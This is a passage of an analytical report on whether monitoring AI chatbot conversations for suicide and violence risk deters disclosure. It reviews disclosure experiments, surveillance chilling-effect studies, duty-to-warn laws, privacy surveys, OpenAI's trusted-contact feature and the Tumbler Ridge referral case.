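The promise with exceptions is the closest to what a chatbot company could truthfully offer if it alerts parents or the police in emergencies. Of the students who heard that version, 62% would return to the doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise and 53% of those whose doctor said nothing about confidentiality. The gap between 62% and 53% could be chance, since the groups had fewer than 200 students. A company that explains its exceptions might therefore get fewer disclosures than one that promises total secrecy, but not necessarily fewer than one that says nothing about confidentiality.

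The drop from 46.5% to 39% means that about 16% fewer students would disclose. If the same proportion of chatbot users in danger kept quiet, the loss would cancel an increase in screening sensitivity from about 75% to 90%. This comparison only illustrates the scale, because the students were reporting what they intended to do in an imagined visit. They were also ordinary students in mandatory classes. A suicidal teenager might care more about secrecy because they have more to hide, or might be too desperate to think about it.

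### A listener in the next room

A 2014 experiment comes closer to chat monitoring because it varied whether people believed a human was listening to their conversation with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for an interview with an animated character. The character began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with more cheerful questions. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person or software really controlled it.

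Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative judgment than those who believed a human was operating the character (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). They also scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression (56.3 and 59.8), though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Whether a human or a computer actually controlled the character made no difference to either score. One participant complained about the people listening: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

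If deterrence depends on what users believe, a company that reads very few conversations could still deter users who think it reads them all, while one that reads many without users knowing could deter nobody.

In their conference paper, Gratch and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. The group's later journal article, apparently about the same 239 recruits, adds some evidence on behavior. *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*, by Hatmaker, quotes the article's abstract, which reports that people who believed they were talking to a computer showed sadness more intensely and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The conference paper's analysis left out more than a third of the recruits, mostly because they later gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the character. This is a weakness because people who doubt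 an experimenter's explanation may also be more guarded in general, so dropping them could have made the two groups less alike.

Unlike the colleague in the next room, chat reviewers read a conversation later, and only if something triggers a flag. Gratch and colleagues cite a survey technique in which people write their answer on paper and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when they tell the interviewer directly, even though they know that someone will eventually read the answer. Delayed reading may therefore inhibit chatbot users less than a live listener would. However, chat reviewers might contact a user's parents or the police, which the colleague would not have done, and that could make users more guarded.

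The effect may also change with familiarity. The paper cites a study in which people tried harder over time to impress a virtual human but less hard to impress a text-based system. If that holds for chatbots, a user who has used one for months may no longer think about who else could read the messages.

### A chatbot that promises to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied what a chatbot told users about its memory. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. The other called itself a companion that would remember everything and get to know the user. Each of the 127 US participants talked to one version twice, about 24 hours apart. They talked once about loneliness and lost relationships and once about harmless subjects such as books and cooking,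 in random order.

People who began with the emotional questions rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the chatbot that would forget, compared with 5.2 with the chatbot that would remember. When people had talked about books the day before, the difference on the emotional questions was small and could have been due to chance. Some participants said the easy conversation had made them more willing to open up.

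Participants did not report being significantly more honest with the forgetful chatbot, but almost all of them said they were very honest (about 6.5 out of 7 on average), so there was little room for a difference. On the emotional questions, they wrote an average of 86 words to the forgetful chatbot and 73 to the other. This difference could also be due to chance, and the researchers counted words without reading the answers. One participant who talked to the companion version admitted keeping some answers vague, which can easily go undetected in a word count.

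The experiment tested memory rather than monitoring, since nobody told participants that a reviewer might read their answers or that an answer could lead to a phone call. The closest real-world parallel is a feature like OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of risk from one conversation into later ones. The result suggests that openly mentioning such a memory would bother people most if they raised something painful the first time they used the chatbot. Memory also had advantages among people who had started with the harmless subjects. Those with the companion version enjoyed the emotional conversation more and were more willing to continue.

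### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In an experiment, researchers can tell participants that someone is listening, but they can't easily make them fear the government. In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. The collection was already under way, so the news changed people's beliefs about surveillance more than the surveillance itself.

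In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the leak to study what people read on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Reading them is legal, but a reader might worry about how it looks. To check this, he had 415 internet users rate how sensitive each topic was, for instance by saying how likely they would be to delete their browser history after reading about it.

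Penney's method, called an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. A gap between the lines at the event suggests an immediate effect, while a change in slope suggests a gradual one. His data covered 81 million page views over 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), views of the 48 articles dropped immediately by more than 30%. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30%, with a larger drop for the topics that raters considered most sensitive.

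The main weakness of an interrupted time series is that other events at about the same time can cause changes that look like the effect being studied. The Signpost points out that Penney's data included only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift was gradual, so it should have affected the slope more than it caused a sudden drop, and Penney also ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check for a general decline. News about terrorism is harder to rule out. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, less than two months before the leaks, and probably sent many people to these articles. Some of the later drop may have been interest returning to normal.

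*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) also covers the periods before and after June 2013, using Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. People had rated how sensitive the terms were in several ways, such as whether a search might interest the government or embarrass the searcher in front of a friend. This design has an advantage over Penney's because it compares sensitive terms with ordinary ones and the United States with other countries. If sensitive searches fall while ordinary ones don't, a general change in how people use Google is an unlikely explanation.

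The effect was much smaller than on Wikipedia, about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it "small but definite" and said a press account that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words was wildly exaggerated. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* relayed an observation that the dip lasted only a few months. In a note that Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker said she had seen reasons to expect no effect, including that the revelations might not have interested many people.

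The 5% figure seems the safer estimate of such effects. A loss that small would matter little for a screen that finds few people, but it would roughly cancel an improvement in sensitivity from 90% to 95%.

Priceonomics reported that the drop in Americans' searches did not extend to personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did search less for these. Americans apparently cut back on what they thought the government was looking for. Similarly, reports of chatbot companies alerting the police about threats might make users more careful about violent language without affecting what they write about depression. Users who expect the company to notify a parent might instead become more guarded about depression but not about violent language.

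Neither study shows that surveillance silenced dangerous people. Almost everyone who reads about dirty bombs is harmless, so nearly all of the lost reading was probably by curious people, students and journalists. If people like these stopped asking about a subject, a screen would produce fewer false positives, but innocent people would be afraid to learn about it.

### Laws that require therapists to warn

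The most alarming evidence comes from therapy. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The authorities detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most states later adopted a version of the rule. Some require therapists to act, while others only permit them to break confidentiality.

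Therapists objected to these laws from the start, arguing that patients would stop talking about violence or stop coming. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tested whether the laws affected homicides by using the fact that states adopted them in different years. His fixed-effects model removes each state's usual homicide rate and the national rise or fall in each year, then estimates whether homicides were higher than expected once a state had a law. The data cover 1981 to 2003, and he adjusted for many other influences, including unemployment, alcohol taxes, drug deaths and police spending.

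Homicides were about 5% higher under laws that required a warning. The published version of the study, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), puts the increase at 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 20 more deaths a year in a state of five million. Laws that only permitted a warning had no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. OpenAI's current practice resembles the permissive laws, since the company decides when to notify the police. Proposals to make such reports compulsory would bring it closer to the laws that required a warning.

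Edwards checked this result in several ways. The increase was about seven percentage points larger when he left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws matter mostly where a patient can name the victim. The laws did not predict higher homicide rates two years before they took effect. They also had little relation to manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so they were probably not just a sign of rising crime. Rules made by judges had similar effects to those made by legislatures, even though a judge ruling on a lawsuit against a therapist is less likely than a legislature to be responding to a rise in murders.

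Even so, the size of the effect is one good reason for doubt. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the share were the same in the United States and the whole effect came from these people, they would have had to commit 50% more homicides. He answers that the laws also affect people they deter from seeking treatment. Including them expands the group, but the change in behavior would still have to be very large.

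The timing of the laws is also a problem, because many states adopted them between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some cities much more than in others. Edwards used cocaine arrests and drug deaths to adjust for this, but neither is a precise measure of violence between dealers. Economists have since shown that this kind of model can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years, because early adopters serve as the comparison group for later ones. A reanalysis with newer methods would be more useful than further checks of the original kind.

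Even if the 5% is right, a chilling effect may not explain it. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided therapy, but therapists may also have turned away patients who seemed likely to cause legal trouble. Edwards doesn't try to separate these explanations. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, but he notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the laws increased their liability. Both problems could occur with chatbots, since users could hold back, and a company could turn them away by banning everyone who mentions violence or training its chatbot to avoid the subject.

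*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found that teenage suicides were about 9% higher in states with duty-to-warn laws, with no such effect among adults. Edwards uses the teenage results to measure how the threat of a report changes what happens between patient and therapist, and the adult results to measure wider effects on mental health services. The finding is worrying for any system that reports on teenagers, but it is also puzzling, because these laws concern threats to other people. Teenagers may not know exactly which confessions a therapist has to report, and may keep quiet about all of them. However, chance findings often appear in one age group and not another, and the study has the same author and legal comparison as the homicide research.

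### People who keep disclosing

Other evidence suggests that people keep revealing a lot to chatbots whatever they think about privacy. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Participants gave more identifying details than the questions required, such as names, places and employers. One group could edit the transcript before the researchers received it, and some of its members added new personal details. Another group also got suggestions from software that highlighted identifying information. They removed significantly more of it, but felt no more in control of their privacy than the others did.

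This fits what researchers call the privacy paradox, in which people express strong concern about privacy but disclose anyway. The participants had no reason to fear the interviewer, and using AI to prepare for a job interview is a much less sensitive subject than suicide. Still, the experiment suggests that many people don't think about who will read their words until something on the screen reminds them.

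If so, the chilling effect of a chatbot monitor depends largely on how visible it is. Monitoring mentioned only in the terms of service may deter very few people from disclosing things, while a notice above the text box could deter many more. A company that wants to maximize detection therefore has a reason to keep quiet about its screening, which conflicts with the argument for informed consent. Secrecy is also easily lost, because one widely reported case of a chatbot company sending police to a user's home could quickly change what millions of people believe about monitoring, much as the Snowden leaks did.

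### Measuring what people leave out

OpenAI publicly described its monitoring in August 2025, and ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, so the announcement clearly did not drive most people away. But total use shows almost nothing about whether it kept people in danger from speaking openly, because they are such a small share of users.

At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 1.35 million people would mention suicide to ChatGPT each week. If a third of them stopped mentioning it but kept using ChatGPT for work and recipes, the number of users would not change. If all of them left, the number of users would fall by 0.15%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

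The flag rate is not much better as a measure. Suppose the share of conversations that a company flags as suicidal falls by 10% after it announces a new alert for parents. The drop could mean that fewer teenagers are in distress or that more of them are keeping quiet. The company may also have changed its classifier or gained many new users who only want help with spreadsheets.

A company could isolate the chilling effect of monitoring by showing a clear notice about it to a random group of users and comparing what they write with what everyone else writes. Random assignment would spread distress, new users and changes to the classifier evenly across the groups, so a lower rate of disclosure among those who saw the notice would be due to the notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 0.15% to 0.135%, a loss of one disclosure in ten, the experiment would need about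 a million users in each group. A university could hardly recruit that many, but they would be about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Such an experiment could still miscount people who switch from plain statements to hints, because a classifier that misses the hints would record them as silent even though a careful reader might understand them. To estimate how many people this affects, the company would need clinicians to read a random sample of unflagged conversations from both groups, which would mean more strangers reading private chats.

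## What users say about trust and monitoring

A company would need about a million users in each group to measure how many of them hold back because of monitoring. A survey needs only a few hundred people, who can also give their reasons. Surveys of chatbot users show what they think of others reading their conversations, and surveys of patients show why some people hide suicidal thoughts even from professionals who could help.

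### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less so than text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances, and about 27% had used it for mental health support.

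This is less contradictory than it sounds, because people also tell doctors sensitive things to get help. It is more surprising that users shared such things without expecting privacy. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

To find out what makes sharing acceptable, the researchers showed each person 30 short scenarios in which an organization received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the type of conversation, consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details. People rated each use from 0 to 100 on how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

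The table shows how ratings changed from a baseline scenario. In the baseline, users consent in advance to a hospital receiving their anonymized conversations, which contain no personal details, to improve people's experience with AI. An asterisk marks differences too large to attribute to chance.

| Change to the baseline scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the user about the collection | −4.2* | +2.4* |
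| Personal details stay in | −2.0* | +2.3* |
| No anonymization | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| The user is told but not asked | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| A government agency receives the data | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| An insurance company receives the data | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| The purpose is to assess mental health | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| The purpose is to fight terrorism | −1.4 | +0.5 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives the data. That fits the results, but the effects are small. The baseline scenario, which included all three safeguards, scored 41 for appropriateness, on the disapproving side of the scale. Without them, the predicted score is about 34. Most people seem to dislike this kind of sharing, and safeguards make it only slightly less objectionable.

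Telling users about the collection mattered, but asking for their consent added almost nothing. However, a survey is a poor way to test whether a clear notice is worth as much as a real choice, because reading that you gave consent in an imaginary scenario is not much like making a decision.

Surprisingly, people rated an insurance company and a hospital about the same as recipients. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average differences of more than about four points between recipients, or between purposes. Opposite opinions may have canceled out in the averages, or people may have skimmed the scenarios. The median respondent finished the survey in 17.5 minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds per scenario.

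None of the scenarios involved an emergency. They described handing over many conversations for a general purpose, whereas risk screening may pass on a single conversation to prevent a death, which people might accept more readily. In such a case, notice and consent would be the only one of the three safeguards that could still be used, because a friend or police officer has to know who is in danger.

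Respondents were willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers (an average of 63), but not their search history (35), the contents of their device (21) or their email (17). Offering a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month in return hardly changed these answers. Such background information would help a company predict suicide risk more accurately, as patients' medical histories helped the hospital algorithm, but most users would probably refuse to provide it.

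### Privacy while typing

The privacy paradox also appears in studies of how people use chatbots. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students thinking aloud as they used a simulated ChatGPT to write emails and summarize documents. The researchers put names, addresses and social security numbers in the materials and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy.

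In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing such details, and offered to remove or replace them. The students then thought more about privacy and protected more information, some of it by hand. Practice may explain part of the change, because the session with the panel always came second. The students were also handling material that the researchers had supplied, rather than their own secrets.

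If a notice about human review had the same effect on someone writing about suicide, they might delete the sentence that would have gotten them help.

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US users who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that the chatbot cared about them or shared their feelings. They still told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and its answers helped. Reminding people that they are talking to software may therefore do little to make them more guarded.

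Many users also don't know who can read their chats. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, conducted in June 2026, listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose conversations, including that employees can read them. Of the respondents, 43% had known none of these facts, and only 25% had known that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo did not weight the results to match the population, and it benefits from worries about privacy because it offers a private chatbot, which it promotes in the same article.

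### Why people hide danger from professionals

Doctors and therapists have long offered confidentiality with exceptions for emergencies, roughly as chatbot companies do now. Many patients still withhold information from them. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples, one limited to people aged 50 and over. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 38% in one sample and 37% in the other had at some time avoided telling a clinician. Among those who had experienced abuse, 42% in both samples had done so.

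The survey also asked why. The answers cover depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault together, and people could choose several.

| Reason for not telling a clinician | Adults of all ages | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | 73% | 71% |
| Not wanting a lecture or judgment | 66% | 53% |
| Not wanting a difficult next step, such as medication or therapy | 62% | 51% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 57% | 53% |

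A chatbot probably reduces the embarrassment and the fear of judgment, as the experiment with an animated interviewer suggested. Monitoring brings back the other two reasons, because it creates a record and can trigger a response the user never requested. If users come to expect a human reviewer, some of the embarrassment may also return.

People who have hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist are especially likely to fear the response. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 such clients to explain in writing why they had hidden these thoughts. Seventy percent said they had feared practical consequences outside therapy. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, which discusses the study, the main fear was involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

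The 70% figure is a share of the people who hid their thoughts, not of everyone in therapy. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites earlier work by Blanchard and Farber in which 31% of therapy patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once.

Other studies describe the same fear. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a 2026 analysis of TikTok posts, found that avoiding hospitalization was the most prominent reason people gave for concealment. Some had been hospitalized after answering honestly, and they often suggested that they regretted their honesty. People who benefited from a hospital stay may be less likely to post about it, so the analysis can't show how common regret is. But the posts may influence what viewers tell their therapists, including viewers who have never been hospitalized.

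Young people also worry about who will find out. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, and doubts about confidentiality were a reason for 26% of them. People with more severe thoughts, a past suicide attempt or a better relationship with the professional were somewhat more likely to have disclosed, although the survey can't show whether the better relationship led to disclosure or resulted from it.

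People sometimes tell software things they won't tell a person. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have answered truthfully both times, since suicidal thoughts can pass within hours. But if many of them hid their thoughts from the interviewer, chatbots receive disclosures that clinicians don't. Users might stop making those disclosures if they began to think their messages went straight to a clinician.

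### Hotline messages and unwanted rescue

Someone who fears hospitalization may see a hotline number as the first step toward it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that crisis hotlines sometimes call law enforcement because they judge a caller to be in imminent danger. People the two consulted, some of whom had been suicidal or had harmed themselves, described this "active rescue" as often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. On its help page about crisis lines, OpenAI says that emergency services are rarely involved and that the listener will try to work with the user first. But a caller who has heard of one bad experience may not be very reassured that such involvement is rare.

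The usual objection to hotline messages is that they end the conversation just when the user has finally disclosed a problem. Saltz and Leibowicz quote researchers led by McBain, who accept that referrals may help but suggest that "hard stops", in which a chatbot gives only a hotline number, can be a missed opportunity. A person who confides in a chatbot may feel dismissed if it immediately tells them to talk to someone else.

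*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its details while searching online about suicide. It also notes that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Refusing a referral is therefore an ordinary reaction, and chatbots should be ready for it.

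Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start. After the first refusal, eight of the 17 stopped mentioning it in at least half of their conversations. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through ten refusals.

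Neither approach deals with the reason for the refusal. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user. If the obstacle is fear of a locked ward, a chatbot could explain what usually happens on a crisis call, or suggest talking to a friend instead. No real people took part, so the audit can't show which replies users would find caring, nagging or cold. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may have.

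Some people who have been suicidal want a chatbot to involve somebody else, provided they choose the person. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues run peer support groups for people who struggle with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. In 2026 they held focus groups with these people about chatbots, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Participants wanted to name someone in advance, while thinking clearly, whom they could turn to when the thoughts became overwhelming. The participants had already found human support useful, so others may be less keen.

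*A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations* suggests why it matters who receives an alert. One patient said of people they had opened up to in the past, "they've used it against me". Another could confide in a fellow patient but not in the staff. If alerts always went to a professional, they would have gone to the wrong person for both patients.

### How ChatGPT's trusted contacts work

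OpenAI launched a trusted-contact feature for adults in ChatGPT on May 7, 2026. Under the current rules, described in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user names one adult in the app's settings, and that person has a week to accept. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account, and either side can end the arrangement later.

When automatic monitoring picks up talk of suicide that seems to point to serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the user's trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

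In the message, OpenAI names the user, tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI includes no quotations or transcripts, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page now refers only to suicide.

Sharing so little protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the contact unable to tell a passing wish to be dead from a plan for tonight. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises talking calmly and privately with the user and asking directly about suicide. It advises calling emergency services if the contact believes the user is in immediate danger, and suggests considering another trusted person who might check on the user if the contact can't reach them. The user has agreed to let one person know, but that person may tell others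 and, if frightened, could call an ambulance the user didn't want.

### Why advance consent may preserve trust

A trusted contact removes some of the reasons people give for hiding suicidal thoughts. The user chooses who will be told and gets a warning before the message goes out. A friend can't admit anyone to a hospital but can call someone who can. False alarms should also do less harm, because the user accepted the risk in advance and the usual result is a phone call from someone they like.

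Some therapists use a similar approach. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians with military-affiliated clients said they explained beforehand what would lead to hospitalization and promised no surprises. The analysis of TikTok posts proposes that therapists and patients agree, before any crisis, on when a hospital stay would be necessary. Both ideas seem sensible, but neither study measured whether patients then disclosed more. The best experimental support is still the trial of confidentiality promises with high school students, where the benefit of a promise with exceptions could have been due to chance.

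The consent covers only the message to the contact and the review that leads to it. OpenAI's software checks conversations whether or not the user has named a contact, so the feature doesn't help someone who objects to this checking.

Advance consent also leaves out many of the people a screen is meant to find. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and naming a contact means asking more of someone. Some have nobody to name. Users may feel pressure to name a controlling partner they need to hide from. Someone who does not want to be stopped can also remove the contact beforehand.

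Other gaps come from the way OpenAI built the feature. Teenagers can't use it, but they have parental alerts if a parent has linked the accounts. It doesn't work in business or university workspaces. It presumably can't help people who use ChatGPT without an account, who made up 16% of the sample in Tran and colleagues' survey.

Many users have probably never heard of the feature. In September 2026, NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had received no notice of it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. By then, the user may no longer be thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention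 center at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If one adult user in 20 had named a contact, and users in danger had done so at the same rate, the feature could reach at most 5% of users in danger, however accurate the monitoring was. Showing the option to every new user would be an easy way to raise that limit without additional surveillance.

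### People whom the surveys miss

People may be wrong when they predict their own behavior in a survey. Nearly half of the therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts said they would be more open if hospitalization were less of a threat, but embarrassment might still have kept them quiet. People may also exaggerate their concern about privacy, since they give up nothing by telling a researcher that their chats are sensitive. Reports of past concealment are better evidence than predictions, although someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a doctor may also hide them when answering a questionnaire.

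Most of these studies also recruited from online panels, whose members had already agreed to answer questions, often for payment. People who distrust anyone who collects their data are less likely to join such panels. The 300 people surveyed by Tran and colleagues were younger on average than US adults and more likely to be Democrats and college graduates. Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot.

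The most important group missing from surveys of current users is people who have stopped using chatbots, or never started, because they expect someone to read what they write. Suppose that monitoring drives away 10% of a chatbot's users, and that 5% of those who stay hold back because of it. A survey of current users would find that monitoring affected 5% of them, but it would have affected 14.5% of the original users. Surveys of therapy clients similarly leave out people who avoid therapy because they fear hospitalization. A chatbot company could reach some of the people its surveys miss by asking everyone who closes an account whether monitoring was a reason.

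## Police reports, missed warnings and access to stored chats

Some people keep quiet because they fear what a company will do with their words. News reports, company statistics and court records give some idea of what companies have done. These sources cover referrals that companies make to police on their own initiative, and demands for stored chats from police, courts or other government agencies.

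### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI's automated review had flagged her ChatGPT messages referring to gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, but the company decided not to. In June 2025, it banned her account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that the activity did not meet OpenAI's higher threshold for a police referral, which required an "imminent" threat.

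OpenAI has confirmed that it issued the ban and did not inform the police at the time. The reports that employees were alarmed and that the messages described gun violence over several days are less certain, because they come from unnamed people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. When BetaKit published its article in February, OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the Canadian government or the public, so outsiders could not judge how serious the messages had looked.

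On February 11, the day after the shooting, OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening a Canadian office. They had arranged the meeting weeks before. According to the province, OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it had potential evidence. The next day, the company asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

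The detection worked. Software flagged the account, and employees took the messages seriously enough to debate calling the police. If there was a mistake, it was the decision not to escalate the case beyond a ban, and a more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision.

The ban may have made the danger harder to see, because OpenAI could no longer read what she would have written on that account. Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a Canadian research center on AI and conflict, told Global News that he wants data on users companies remove for threatening themselves or others, and on whether anyone followed up.

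### The meaning of "imminent"

A requirement that danger be imminent suits an emergency call better than an attack that may be months away. Even if OpenAI's staff had correctly predicted in June 2025 that the user would attack someone the following February, they could have concluded that the danger was not imminent.

OpenAI told BetaKit in February that it was reviewing its referral criteria in light of the case. The criteria then required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The policy it published in April refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm, without the words "serious physical", and keeps the criteria flexible. The new standard looks looser, but it still refers to imminent risk, the part of the old standard that mattered most in this case. OpenAI doesn't explain how staff should judge whether violence is imminent when the user has given no hint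 of timing.

Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, told Global News that a lower reporting threshold would lead companies to report people who pose no danger, which could stigmatize them, and that a threshold that is too high would miss real threats, as may have happened here.

Whether OpenAI should have reported this account depends partly on how many others looked just as alarming. Suppose there were 1,000 and only one belonged to a future attacker. Reporting all of them would do more good than harm only if the good done by the one correct report were more than 999 times the harm done by each needless one. Many people would accept 999 needless reports if the correct one were certain to save eight lives. But if police could prevent only one such attack in ten, the good of saving those lives would have to be about 10,000 times the harm of a needless report.

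The figure of 1,000 is invented, because OpenAI has not said how many accounts it bans for violence or how many of those bans its staff debate. People who know how this case ended will tend to overestimate how clearly the account stood out. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that, in hindsight, reporting the account would have been good, but that OpenAI's process and high standard sounded "quite reasonable".

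### Users whom OpenAI did report

OpenAI has publicly cited two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the cases those stories cover.

In one case, the authorities accuse a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him, and he spent 54 days in custody. He was released on August 13 but had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and Rijo reports no conviction.

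If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. If it is false, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom and contact with his son, which is far worse than an unnecessary police visit. It is hard for a company to estimate the harm of a referral in advance because, although it may know what its own staff will do, it doesn't know what a prosecutor in another country will do.

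The farmer's lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators saw less of the conversation than OpenAI's reviewers could. The replies might show that the user had asked for a story, or that the chatbot had introduced an idea that he then repeated. They might also make his messages look worse. Either way, a later review is less useful when it has less information than the earlier one.

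The other story, from a Florida television station, concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach.

### Why published cases can't give an error rate

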